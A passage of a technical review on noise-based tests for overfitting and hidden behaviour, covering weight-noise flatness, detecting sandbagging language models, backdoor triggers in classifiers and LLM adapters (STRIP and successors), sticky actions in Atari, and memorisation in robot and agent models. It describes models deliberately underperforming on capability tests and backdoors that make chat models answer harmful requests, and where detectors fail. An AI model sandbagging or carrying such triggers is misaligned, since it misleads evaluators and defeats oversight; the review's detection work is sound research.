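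A tester therefore needs to know whether training loss counts as low, and Arpit suggests a fixed threshold but does not say what it should be. In the experiments on pet photographs, TPV worked for the reported networks, which were trained with AdamW, a variant of SGD that left a low training loss. In preliminary runs with plain SGD, the networks memorised fewer of the wrong labels, training loss stayed higher, and TPV was a poor guide to test loss.

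### Rescaling the weights

Arpit discusses a more basic objection to flatness that Dinh and colleagues raised in 2017. Rescaling the weights can change the flatness of the loss without changing the function the network computes.

A single ReLU unit with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b outputs b × max(0, ax). Multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 leaves the output the same for every x. At x = 1, with a = b = 1, the slopes with respect to the two weights are 1 and 1, and the sum of their squares is 2. After rescaling to a = 10 and b = 0.1, the slopes are 0.1 and 10, and the sum of their squares is 100.01. With noise of variance 0.0001 in each weight, the output variance therefore rises from 0.0002 to 0.01. The two networks make exactly the same predictions, so one cannot have overfitted more than the other, but their TPVs differ by a factor of 50.

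Arpit replies that SGD and rounding prevent real networks from reaching their best weights exactly, so a sharp minimum does cause errors in practice. This is a good answer if the question is how a network will cope with rounding, but it does not answer the objection if the question is whether the undisturbed network has overfitted, because rescaling changes TPV without changing that network's test error.

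Noise proportional to each weight avoids the problem in this example. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1% of each weight, the output variance is 0.0002 before and after rescaling. Rescaling can still affect Arpit's label-noise formula, because the formula assumes the smallest change in the weights that fits the errors, and rescaling changes which one is smallest.

### Detecting deliberate underperformance in language models

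Companies and governments test language models for dangerous abilities before deciding how to release them. These tests give false reassurance if a model deliberately scores below its real ability, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting sandbagging by adding noise to a model's weights.

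They expect noise to make an ordinary model worse, because it damages abilities that the model is already using. In a model that underperforms on purpose, noise may disrupt the underperformance before it destroys the ability, so the score can rise. The sign of the change matters here, not the amount of variation, and measuring it requires questions with known answers. The procedure is as follows:

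1. Score the model without noise.
2. Add independent, normally distributed noise to the weights and score the model again, at 100 noise levels with standard deviations from 0.0001 to 0.01.
3. Divide the highest score by the score without noise to get the improvement ratio.
4. Repeat the sweep with new noise, five times in all, and keep the highest ratio.

Sweeping over many noise levels is sensible because the most effective level was 0.0004 for one model, 0.0012 for another and 0.0052 for a third.

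The experiments used eight open models from 2024 or earlier. Most had between 7 billion and about 120 billion parameters, and some were smaller. The tests covered general knowledge, school science, hazardous knowledge and school mathematics (GSM8K). The table shows some of the 24 comparisons.

| Model | Test | Ratio, ordinary | Ratio, underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
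| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Phi-3-medium | School science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GSM8K | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | School science | 1.00 | 2.74 |
| Mistral Large | GSM8K | 1.08 | 1.52 |

Across all 24 comparisons, the ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for ordinary models and from 1.18 to 10.29 for underperforming models, so the two ranges are close but do not overlap. Most of the figures are averages over repeated tests, but those for the two largest models come from single tests.

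High ratios on multiple-choice questions can overstate how much ability the noise recovered. A ratio of 10.29 means that Phi-3-medium scored below 10% without noise, whereas guessing between four options would score about 25%. Noise that made its answers random would have produced a ratio above 2.5 without recovering any knowledge. A score that far below guessing is suspicious even without a noise test. The GSM8K results are better evidence of recovered ability, because random guesses at a numerical answer are almost never right.

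Tice and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate the two groups using only the improvement ratio. On models left out of its training, it was right 96.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a simpler linear rule. With one sweep instead of five, the classifier was right 84.6% of the time and the linear rule 86.9%. Half of the examples came from underperforming models, which is unlikely in ordinary use. If 1 model in 100 were underperforming and the classifier erred 3.8% of the time in both directions, about four out of five warnings would be false.

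The most realistic case was Mistral Large, which underperformed in one setting even though it was instructed to do its best. Without noise it solved 20 of 30 GSM8K problems, while two noisy copies solved all 30. In its written reasoning, the model without noise sometimes justified giving a wrong answer, and the two noisy copies gave no such justification. This result comes from one model on 30 problems, and the underperformance was fragile, since a small change to the prompt also removed it.

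The method depends on the underperformance being more fragile than the ability. Tice and colleagues warn that this may not hold on harder tests, such as software engineering, where slight noise may break the ability itself. They also say it is unclear whether the results apply to underperformance that arises during a model's original training.

### Ordinary models can improve too

The method also assumes that noise never substantially improves an ordinary model, an assumption that later work has weakened. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and measured how often the score on a task rose by a given margin. The share of noise samples that raised the score this much grew steadily with model size. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.005, in the middle of the range that Tice and colleagues used.

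Most of the helpful disturbances improved some tasks and harmed others. Gan and Isola used helpful disturbances in a training method that tries many at random, keeps the best, and chooses each answer by a vote across the resulting models. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, the method mostly matched or beat standard methods that used the same amount of computation. Gan and Isola note that part of the gain came from better-formatted answers.

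Some of the apparent improvement is luck, because taking the highest of several hundred noisy scores favours copies that happened to do well on those particular questions. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a check for this, which tests 300 disturbed copies of a model and retests the 20 with the highest scores on different questions. On GSM8K, some of the selected copies still beat the original in 12 of 18 models, but on average only 20% of them did. The same check would improve the test for underperformance, which uses the same questions to find its maximum and to report its result. Luck could plausibly explain a ratio of 1.18, but probably not a ratio of 5.

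*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) reports that adding a fixed random number to each logit, with the weights unchanged, recovers the gains from weight noise and sometimes exceeds them. A higher score under weight noise could therefore reflect a change in which words the model favours rather than a hidden ability. A tester who sees a higher score should read the answers before drawing a conclusion, as Tice and colleagues did with Mistral Large.

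### Independent tests

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested detection methods under more realistic conditions. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team had to identify which ones did. The second team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, when it could also train the models.

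The team did not use noise during the game. The researchers tried it afterwards, when they already knew the answers, and called it "fuzzing". They thought it showed promise but found no strong evidence that it would have won the game. The most effective method was to train each model on a single correct example of the task, which restored full performance in every underperforming model. But this training sometimes raised the scores of ordinary models too, so a higher score did not prove underperformance with this method either.

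EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried weight noise on a related problem, telling misaligned language models from aligned ones. It used POSER, a benchmark containing models deliberately trained to be misaligned. The original POSER study had separated the two kinds well by adding noise to the activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. EleutherAI repeated this at one layer and found that large disturbances changed the output probabilities of misaligned models more than those of aligned models.

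Weight noise did not have this effect. Misaligned models changed slightly less than aligned ones on average, and the difference was too small to separate the two groups well. Restricting the noise to the layer used for the activation test did not help.

The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of adding noise to weights rather than activations. The activation test worked only with large disturbances, while EleutherAI scaled its weight noise to produce a small, fixed change in the output probabilities. Larger weight noise might have given a different result.

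EleutherAI also used weight noise to look for individual inputs on which a model behaved abnormally. It scored each method by the probability that a random abnormal input is ranked as more abnormal than a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. Flagging inputs whose outputs changed under small weight changes scored 0.38, worse than guessing. A more elaborate version scored 0.57, while the best method based on activations scored 0.76. The group stopped pursuing weight noise and turned to measuring how a model's behaviour depends on its training data.

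## Hidden triggers in image classifiers: when low variance is the warning

EleutherAI's weight noise could not pick out abnormal inputs, but noise added to the input can pick out one kind, images with a backdoor trigger. A trigger is a pattern, such as a small white square in one corner, that an attacker plants through training so that the model gives a chosen output whenever it appears. Finding these images means looking for low variance instead of high, because the model's output varies *less* under noise for an image with a working trigger than for an ordinary image.

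### Entropy around a single image

Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, measure how often noise changes the class that a network predicts for one image. Their measure, W, needs no label:

1. Make n copies of the image and add fresh, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Record the predicted class of each copy, and write pₖ for the share of copies in class k.
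3. Compute the entropy of these shares, W = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

With base-2 logarithms, an image whose 100 copies all land in one class has W = 0. If 60 copies land in one class and 40 in another, W = 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32 = 0.97. With ten classes, W reaches its maximum of 3.32 when each class gets a tenth of the copies. W does not depend on whether the predictions are right.

With too few copies, W is too low because rare classes are often missed. A class with a 1% share has about a 10% chance of appearing among 10 copies and a 92% chance among 250. Grosse and colleagues found that W changed little beyond about 250 copies. The choice of σ matters more. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images with pixel values from 0 to 1, W no longer varied between images at σ = 0.01.

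Grosse and colleagues first proposed W as a measure of overfitting. They used small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, with 250 test images and 500 noisy copies of each. When the noise was small, W was lower around training images than around test images. They also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones and with networks that started from bad initial weights, which encourage overfitting. Adversarial training uses deliberately misleading inputs and tends to smooth the function. Ranking the networks by W gave the expected order: adversarially trained, ordinary, badly initialised.

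The difference between training and test images is surprising, because Forouzesh and colleagues found that their sensitivity S was practically the same on both sets for the few architectures they checked. Arpit's measure of weight noise also matched on training and test inputs.

The most likely explanation is that S measures how far the logits move, while W reflects only movements that change the predicted class. Suppose noise shifts the difference between two logits by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation 1 for every image. Any measure of how far the logits move is then the same for every image. But training pushes the logits of training images apart, so the difference might be 4 for a training image and only 1 for a test image. The noise then changes the predicted class about 3 times in 100,000 for the training image and 16 times in 100 for the test image, so W is practically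 0 for the first and 0.63 for the second.

If this is right, both findings can be true of the same network. The two papers also used different networks and noise, and S is a single number computed over all the images, while W is computed separately for each image. So only a comparison on the same networks would settle the question.

### Why a trigger steadies the prediction

Security researchers had often explained backdoors as a form of overfitting. An attacker might train a network to call a boot a shirt whenever the picture has a square in the corner. Since the picture is still almost entirely a boot, one would guess that the network has learned a narrow exception among the boots. A little noise should then make the network call the image a boot again, so W should be high.

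Grosse and colleagues found the reverse when they computed W for 25 test images, with and without a trigger that the network had learned. The trigger produced the attacker's label 99% of the time on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 9% for a pattern that had not appeared in training. With the working trigger, W was consistently low, most clearly when the noise was large. In the revised version, published in *Computers & Security*, Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2022) added that the effect was stronger for triggers that worked more often.

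The low variance comes from the attacker's training data. The poisoned images show many different objects and have only the trigger and the label in common. A network that fits them learns to ignore everything in them except the trigger, so noise in the rest of the image does not change its prediction.

The first version of the paper concluded that backdoors "underfit". The word is awkward because the network has fitted the trigger almost perfectly, and the trigger also works on new images. "Overfit" is wrong too, since the planted pattern is a real regularity of the poisoned data. Around a triggered image, the network behaves most like a constant function. The revised version avoids the problem by calling the effect "backdoor smoothing".

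Undertraining may account for part of the contrast in the CIFAR-10 results. Grosse and colleagues trained those networks only briefly, to about 60% accuracy on clean images, while the trigger worked more than 99% of the time. Many clean images in such a network probably lie close to a class boundary, which raises their W. The Fashion-MNIST networks also showed the contrast, with about 90% accuracy on clean images.

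### Triggers that nobody planted

In the first version of the paper, Grosse and colleagues also used the contrast to test whether a suspected pattern is a trigger. The tester computes W for 25 clean images, adds the pattern to the same images, computes W again, and compares the two sets of values with a standard statistical test. They tried three such tests on three clean and nine backdoored networks for each dataset, checking five patterns on every network. They scored how well each test ranked real triggers above harmless patterns, where guessing would score 0.5, as in EleutherAI's comparison. On Fashion-MNIST, with only 250 poisoned training images, two tests scored 1.0 and the third 0.94. On CIFAR-10, with 15% of the training data poisoned, the scores were 0.99, 0.89 and 0.80.

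These are good scores, but the tester must already suspect the right pattern. To find candidates, the tester can search, for each class, for a small pattern that makes the network assign every image to that class. Grosse and colleagues ran an existing method for this search on both clean and backdoored networks, then applied their test to the patterns it found. The test flagged all of them, including those from clean networks. When they added the patterns to training images that the search had not used, the networks assigned every image to the target class.

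Clean networks therefore contain patterns that work just like planted triggers. Low W under a pattern shows that the pattern overrides the rest of the image, but not how the network came to behave that way. An alarm on a clean network is a false alarm if the goal is to detect tampering. It may still be a useful warning to someone deciding whether to use the network, because an attacker who found such a pattern could exploit it as easily as a planted one.

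The tests mostly did about as well as guessing, or worse, on universal adversarial perturbations, which are disturbances that cause errors on many images, though not necessarily the same error. This makes sense if W falls only when a pattern pushes every image into one class.

### STRIP

A defender usually has no suspected pattern, only a stream of incoming images, some of which may carry a trigger. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, check each image as it arrives. The name stands for "strong intentional perturbation", and the disturbance is much stronger than pixel noise:

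1. Draw N clean images at random from a small held-out set. The main experiments used N = 100.
2. Blend each of them with a copy of the incoming image by adding the two together, pixel by pixel, with fixed weights.
3. Run the network on every blend and compute the entropy of its class probabilities, −(y₁ log₂ y₁ + y₂ log₂ y₂ + …).
4. Average the N entropies, and raise the alarm if the average is at or below a threshold.

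In an example with handwritten digits, the attacker planted a square of nine pixels that made the network answer 7. When a clean 8 was blended in turn with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the network's answers varied. When the same 8 carried the square, the network answered 7 for every blend.

STRIP measures how unsure the network is about each blend, not how much its predictions differ between blends, although Gao and colleagues describe low entropy as a lack of randomness in the predicted classes. If the network assigns one blend to "cat" and another to "dog", each with complete confidence, both predictions have an entropy of 0, so STRIP's average is 0, whereas W is 1. The method works because a network is normally unsure about a blend of two clean images. If a network stayed confident about such blends, their entropy would give STRIP little information.

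The defender needs only clean images to set the threshold. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and assume that the entropies of clean images are normally distributed. For one CIFAR-10 network, these entropies had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. A false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, at about 0.27 (the paper gives 0.28). The assumption fails for very low rates. For the digit network with the square trigger, a rate of 0.05% would require a negative threshold, but entropy cannot be negative.

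Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each of five cases. With the false alarm rate set to 1%, STRIP missed no triggered images in four of the cases, two using CIFAR-10, one using traffic signs and one using digits with a heart-shaped trigger. For digits with the square trigger it missed 1.85%, although they write in the text that the miss rate was always below 1%. The entropies were widely separated in one of the CIFAR-10 cases, where the lowest among clean images was 0.029 and the highest among triggered images was about 0.000000008.

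As with the classifier for underperforming models, most alarms would still be false if triggered images were rare. The networks were also small, with at most about 300,000 parameters.

The test requires modest computation. On traffic signs, 10 blends were enough to separate clean from triggered images completely. Making and classifying the blends took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 milliseconds for the original prediction.

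### The trigger has to survive the blending

STRIP can detect a trigger only if it still works after the blending, because the predictions then keep their low entropy. When a fragile trigger stops working, the entropy rises and the image looks clean, as *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) confirms.

Some of STRIP's misses are harmless for the same reason. Gao and colleagues examined 10 triggered images that STRIP missed on a shallow CIFAR-10 network. Even before blending, six of them did not produce the attacker's label, and the network classified three of those six correctly. STRIP also detected a faint trigger. When the trigger was 90% transparent, the attack still succeeded on 99.93% of images, and STRIP missed 0.10% at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

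Gao and colleagues tested a large trigger, a 70% transparent cartoon figure laid over the whole image. STRIP made no errors of either kind, but the margin was small. The lowest entropy for a clean image was 0.0035, and the highest for a triggered image was 0.0024. A threshold between those two values separates the images perfectly, but a defender who had never seen a triggered image could not know where to put it.

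STRIP also depends on the trigger working on any image. An attacker can train a network so that the trigger works only on some classes, which makes the prediction depend on the rest of the image again. In one experiment, the network classified triggered images from seven CIFAR-10 classes as "horse" 98.2% of the time, but did so for only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Triggered images from the seven classes still had a visibly different distribution of entropies from clean ones. A defender with examples of both could use this difference, but one with only clean images could not set a reliable threshold, and Gao and colleagues accept that STRIP is not effective against such triggers.

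STRIP's designers also considered an attacker who knows about the defence and trains the network to give clean and triggered images similar entropies. The attack hid the difference, and the trigger still worked on 99.95% of images. But it raised the entropies of clean images above 3, close to the maximum of 3.32, compared with a normal average of about 1.1 for the same trigger. A defender who plotted the clean entropies before choosing a threshold would see that something was wrong with the network. This is only one attempted evasion, devised by the designers themselves, so it is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

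### Text and speech

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) extends STRIP to text and sound. Sound can be blended much like images, but words cannot, so for text the method replaces 70% of the words in each copy. The replacements are the most distinctive words from another text, because words like "the" and "of" would disturb the meaning less.

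They also dropped the assumption of a normal distribution. The defender sorts the entropies of the clean examples and sets the threshold at the rank that matches the chosen false-alarm rate. With 2,000 clean examples and a rate of 1%, the threshold is the 20th lowest value.

Replacing words removes parts of a trigger, whereas blending only fades it. The trigger for film reviews was seven words at fixed positions in a 100-word text. After 70 random replacements, about two of the seven remain on average, and in about 7% of copies none do. The method therefore works only if the network responds to fragments of the trigger, and the error rates are higher than for images. The table shows the percentage of triggered inputs that the method missed at three false-alarm rates. For speech, the table excludes inputs whose trigger had failed.

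| Task and network | Missed at 3% false alarms | Missed at 1% | Missed at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, new words from either class | 10.3 | 24.0 | 32.6 |
| Film reviews, new words from the opposite class | 2.05 | 7.10 | 19.9 |
| Consumer complaints, recurrent network | 3.50 | 19.6 | 36.9 |
| Consumer complaints, convolutional network | 0.15 | 6.10 | 13.1 |
| Spoken digits, one-dimensional convolutional network | 3.55 | 5.35 | 8.05 |

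The first two rows use the same network and the same trigger. Reviews are either positive or negative, so words taken at random often come from a review of the same kind and leave a clean review's prediction unchanged. Taking words only from reviews of the opposite kind makes predictions on clean reviews less stable, and so easier to tell from predictions on triggered ones. The disturbance has to be strong enough to change a clean prediction but too weak to destroy the trigger, and the right strength depends on the task.

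In the text results, the share of missed triggers can also depend heavily on the chosen false-alarm rate. For a recurrent network on complaints text, lowering that rate from 3% to 1% raises the share of missed triggers from 3.5% to 19.6%.

### Language models

Developers of defences still use the idea. *SpeechGuard* (2026) perturbs the sound wave to protect speech-recognition models and sets its threshold from the entropies of harmless recordings. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) lists the text version of STRIP among perturbation-based detectors. Two direct tests on language models had much less encouraging results.

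*Probe before You Talk* (2025) examines chat models with a trigger that makes them answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The paper adapts STRIP by adding an unrelated question about learning to fly a kite to the end of a prompt and measuring how much this changes the probabilities for the first word of the reply. The scores of triggered and clean prompts overlapped heavily, although the probabilities should change less when the trigger is present.

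The test probably failed because this kind of trigger only makes the model willing to comply, whereas an image trigger forces one label. The reply still depends on the request, so the added question can change it whether or not the trigger is there. The test was also weaker than the original STRIP, since it used one added question instead of 100 blends and checked only the first word. It appears in a paper that proposes a rival method, so its designers had little reason to make it as strong as possible.

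In the second test, the effect was reversed. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, studied adapters, which are small files of extra weights that users download to fit a language model to a particular task. These adapters labelled prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a model, so the output was a choice between two classes, as in the film reviews. The entropy ranged from 0.088 to 0.263 for three clean adapters and from 0.479 to 0.528 for three poisoned ones. A defender who treated low entropy as a warning would have ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every poisoned one.

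With only three adapters of each kind, a complete separation in this direction would occur by chance 1 time in 20, so the reversal may not hold generally. It is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the method on adapters. A defender could learn which direction indicates poisoning by testing adapters known to be poisoned, but STRIP's main attraction was that it required only clean examples.

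## Game-playing agents: random disturbances that expose memorised action sequences

A game-playing agent makes thousands of choices in a row, each of which affects what it sees next. Researchers usually train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from the resulting score. They want the agent to choose its actions by looking at the screen, but if the game always runs the same way, it can score well by replaying a fixed list of actions and ignoring the screen.

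A memorised action sequence is hard to detect from scores alone, because researchers have often trained and tested agents on the same game. The sequence works as well in testing as in training, so the overfitting doesn't show up as a gap between the two scores.

### The Brute

The Arcade Learning Environment, a standard testbed, runs dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that almost all of these games are deterministic. Each one starts in the same state every time, and the same actions always lead to the same outcome.

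Some of the paper's authors had built a search method, the Brute, to exploit this:

1. Play the game and store every sequence of actions tried, with the points it earned, as a branch of a tree.
2. Work backwards from the ends of the branches to find the best action at each point. One try per branch is enough, because repeating it would give the same result.
3. Replay the best sequence found so far, with an occasional random action to look for a better one.

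The Brute stores the screens too, but in a deterministic game they add no information, because the actions already determine them. It cannot apply what it learned in one situation to a similar one. Even so, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games in an earlier comparison.

### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues proposed a small change to the testbed, which they call sticky actions. At every frame, with probability 0.25, the environment repeats the action it executed in the previous frame instead of the one the agent chose.

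The delays are short, averaging a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds at 60 frames per second. A new action starts at once with probability 0.75, one frame late with probability 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19, and two frames late with probability 0.05. An agent that watches the screen can see the effect of a delay and correct for it, unlike one that replays a fixed list of actions.

Suppose a list contains 20 actions, each different from the one before, and each has a 75% chance of starting on time. The probability that the whole list runs unaltered is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Agents commonly choose an action every fourth frame, so 20 choices last only 1.3 seconds. The probability depends on the number of changes, because repeating an action has no effect if the next action on the list is the same. A list of 20 actions with only five changes runs unaltered 24% of the time. An altered list can still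 score points if its timing does not need to be exact.

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two methods that respond to the screen. Sarsa(λ) estimates each action's value from hand-designed features of the image, and DQN estimates it with a neural network. Each method played 50 million frames of each game, and the table gives average scores over the last 100 games of training.

| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ), normal | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
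|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute had the highest score in Asterix and Space Invaders without sticky actions, but with them it came last in every game and lost 62% to 100% of its score. Sarsa(λ) lost 1% to 19%, while DQN's results ranged from a loss of 11% to a gain of 2%.

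The table shows that the Brute could not learn under noise, probably because almost every game followed a path that was not in its tree. It does not show what happens when noise is added to an agent trained without it, because the methods were trained as well as scored with sticky actions. An earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, is closer to such a test. Agents evolved without noise did significantly worse under several kinds of mild randomness. Agents evolved with noise scored lower in the deterministic games but coped better with randomness.

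The delays caused by sticky actions can make a game harder for any player, so a small drop in score is not a sign of memorisation. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduces a reinforcement learning software framework, found that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both DQN and the more advanced Rainbow, but Rainbow still scored higher.

### Random starting positions

An older remedy is to vary the start of the game. The game either runs for a random number of frames, up to 30, before the agent acts, or begins from a position taken from a human player's game. A single memorised action sequence will then usually fail because it no longer fits the starting position.

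Machado and colleagues conclude that methods like the Brute still perform well after a random wait at the start, because the game is deterministic from then on. Such a method can learn a separate list of actions for each start. *First return, then explore* (2020) likewise notes that 30 possible starts make memorisation harder but not impossible. In Freeway, waiting at the start has no effect at all. With sticky actions, by contrast, each of 20 changes of action can happen on time or late, which gives over a million patterns.

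Another alternative is to replace some of the agent's choices with random actions, but this can ruin good play. In Q\*bert, one wrong move can send the character off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, an agent can cancel a risky move early, and the game will probably register the change before the character reaches the edge.

### Agents that memorise levels

Sticky actions expose memorised action sequences well, but an agent can overfit in other ways. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in between 10 and 10,000 mazes, then tested them in new mazes. (This group is separate from the two led by other researchers named Zhang.) The best agents reached the maximum reward in training however many mazes they trained on, but those trained on only 10 did badly in new ones.

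In a harsher experiment, each object in a training maze had a 50% chance of switching between good and bad. The switches were fixed for each maze, so an agent could learn them only by memorisation. With few training mazes, the agents still came close to the maximum reward.

Zhang and colleagues then added sticky actions and random starts, first during training and then as a test of trained agents. Neither reliably prevented or detected the overfitting. This makes sense because these agents responded to the screen. An agent that has memorised which objects are good in a particular maze can recover from a delayed step and still collect them. It has to be tested on new mazes to show that its knowledge does not transfer. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also measures overfitting by varying the number of training environments.

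### Current practice with Atari games

Sticky actions are now the default in the Arcade Learning Environment. The Farama Foundation's documentation, *Environment Specifications*, gives a repeat probability of 0.25 and urges researchers to keep and report this setting. According to the Farama Foundation, environments labelled v0 and v5 use 0.25, but those labelled v4 use 0. EnvPool, a separate package for running many games at once, also defaults to 0. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the settings match.

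Human testers noticed no lag at 0.25, but did at higher values. This is a sensible limit for games made for people, since human players cannot time every button press to a single frame either. In robotics, the right amount of noise is easier to determine because engineers can measure the noise on the robot.

### Matching the noise to a real robot

Training a robot controller in simulation is much faster than training it on the robot, but the controller may rely on features of the simulation that the real world lacks. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how noise in the simulation affects this reliance. They used the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, and based their simulation on measurements of its sensors and motors.

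The researchers evolved small neural networks to control the simulated robot, repeatedly copying and altering the networks that did best. The two tasks were avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp. For each task, they did five evolutionary runs at each of three noise levels: none, the level measured on the real robot, and double that level. They then loaded the resulting controllers onto the real robot and gave each a mark out of 10 for how closely the robot's behaviour matched the simulation.

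| Noise in the simulation | Match with reality, obstacles | Match with reality, lamp | Quality in simulation, obstacles | Quality in simulation, lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

Measured noise gave the best match on both tasks. The evidence is weak because each figure is an average of five subjective marks from the researchers, and the individual marks overlap. Jakobi and colleagues thought it was probably a coincidence that the same noise level also gave the best behaviour within the simulation.

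One controller, evolved without noise, made turns of exactly 90 degrees and could circle the simulated room forever. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off this path and hit obstacles on the side where the controller did not respond to them.

The other controller evolved with double noise and depended on it. It used a light sensor on each side of the robot, each driving the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensor readings were slightly too low to drive the wheels together. In the simulation, the extra noise occasionally pushed both readings high enough at once, and the robot moved forward. The real sensors were less noisy, so the robot mostly jittered from side to side and sometimes backed away from the lamp. This controller scored 7 for quality in the simulation but only 2 for its match with reality.

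The second controller would have passed a test with double noise, although it was useless on the real robot. A controller that copes with a large disturbance therefore may not cope with a smaller one. Noise has to match the kind and size of variation that the system will actually meet. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, a later paper, likewise interprets this experiment and an earlier one as support for matching the simulation to real conditions.

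### Memorised movements in current robot models

Similar problems have appeared in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A common benchmark, LIBERO, tests models on the tasks they trained on, with only tiny changes in where the objects start. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes and tested three models that succeed more than 90% of the time on the original benchmark.

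Two of the models, OpenVLA and π0, failed completely when the objects were moved. The third, π0.5, still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks. The robot arm moved towards the object's old position, and it still made the grasping movement when the object was gone. This suggests that the models did not simply detect the new position and fail to reach it.

The models also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. As with backdoor triggers, low variation is a warning sign, because a robot that follows instructions should not carry out a task that the instruction doesn't describe.

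An average over several kinds of disturbance can hide such failures. *RageVLA* (2026) points out that OpenVLA scores 0.52 overall on LIBERO-PRO even though it solves none of the tests with moved objects or changed tasks. If the overall score is a plain average of the five kinds of test, OpenVLA averages about 0.87 on the other three.

*RageVLA* presents a model that takes object positions as input and tests whether the model uses them. Changing only these inputs, while leaving the scene as it was in training, changed the model's movements. A model replaying a memorised movement would have made the same movement as before.

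Newer models do better, but their scores still depend on the disturbance. A model in *Beyond Which* (2026) succeeds 98.9% of the time on LIBERO, but 88.2% on LIBERO-Plus and 62.2% on LIBERO-PRO, which are both altered versions of LIBERO. According to *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), LIBERO-Plus covers seven kinds of change, including lighting, camera position, sensor noise and object layout. Changing the layout cut the success rate of that paper's model by 21.3 percentage points, to 67.3%.

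### Renamed actions for language-model agents

Language models can also act as agents, for example by searching a website or querying a database through a set of named commands. Tests of these agents often vary between runs because web pages change. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) treats this variation as a defect and argues that agents need deterministic environments, because small chances of failure add up over a long task. The concern is reasonable for an agent doing real work, but a deterministic test cannot distinguish skill from a memorised sequence of actions. Uncontrolled variation is not a good test of memorisation either, because the tester has no undisturbed run for comparison.

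*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed change instead of random disturbances to test agents trained to imitate recorded runs of a stronger model. Such an agent may learn what each command does, or only which words usually come next. The test, PIPE, renames the commands but keeps the tasks and the descriptions of what each command does. One version uses synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and the other uses meaningless symbols. The change is realistic because software developers do rename commands.

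The table shows some of the results from 16 environments. WebShop is a simulated online shop.

| Agent | Task | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-14b (trained on recorded runs) | WebShop | 61.2 | 4.44 | 3.08 |
| AgentLM-70b (trained on recorded runs) | Database | 42 | 2 | 13.3 |
| AgentLM-14b (trained on recorded runs) | Database | 38 | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | WebShop | 46 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
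| GPT-5-mini | WebShop | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 |

Agents without this training were mostly stable, which suggests that renaming did not usually make the tasks harder. GPT-5-mini's collapse on WebShop is an exception, so a low score with symbols does not prove memorisation. Individual runs provide more direct evidence. Some trained agents kept issuing the old command after the environment had repeatedly rejected it, while untrained agents almost never did.

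The AgentLM models are based on Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Gu and colleagues also trained newer models, which kept more of their gains after the renaming. On a set of simulated science tasks, training raised Gemma3-12b's score by 46 points with the original names and by an average of about 21 points, nearly half as much, with the new ones.

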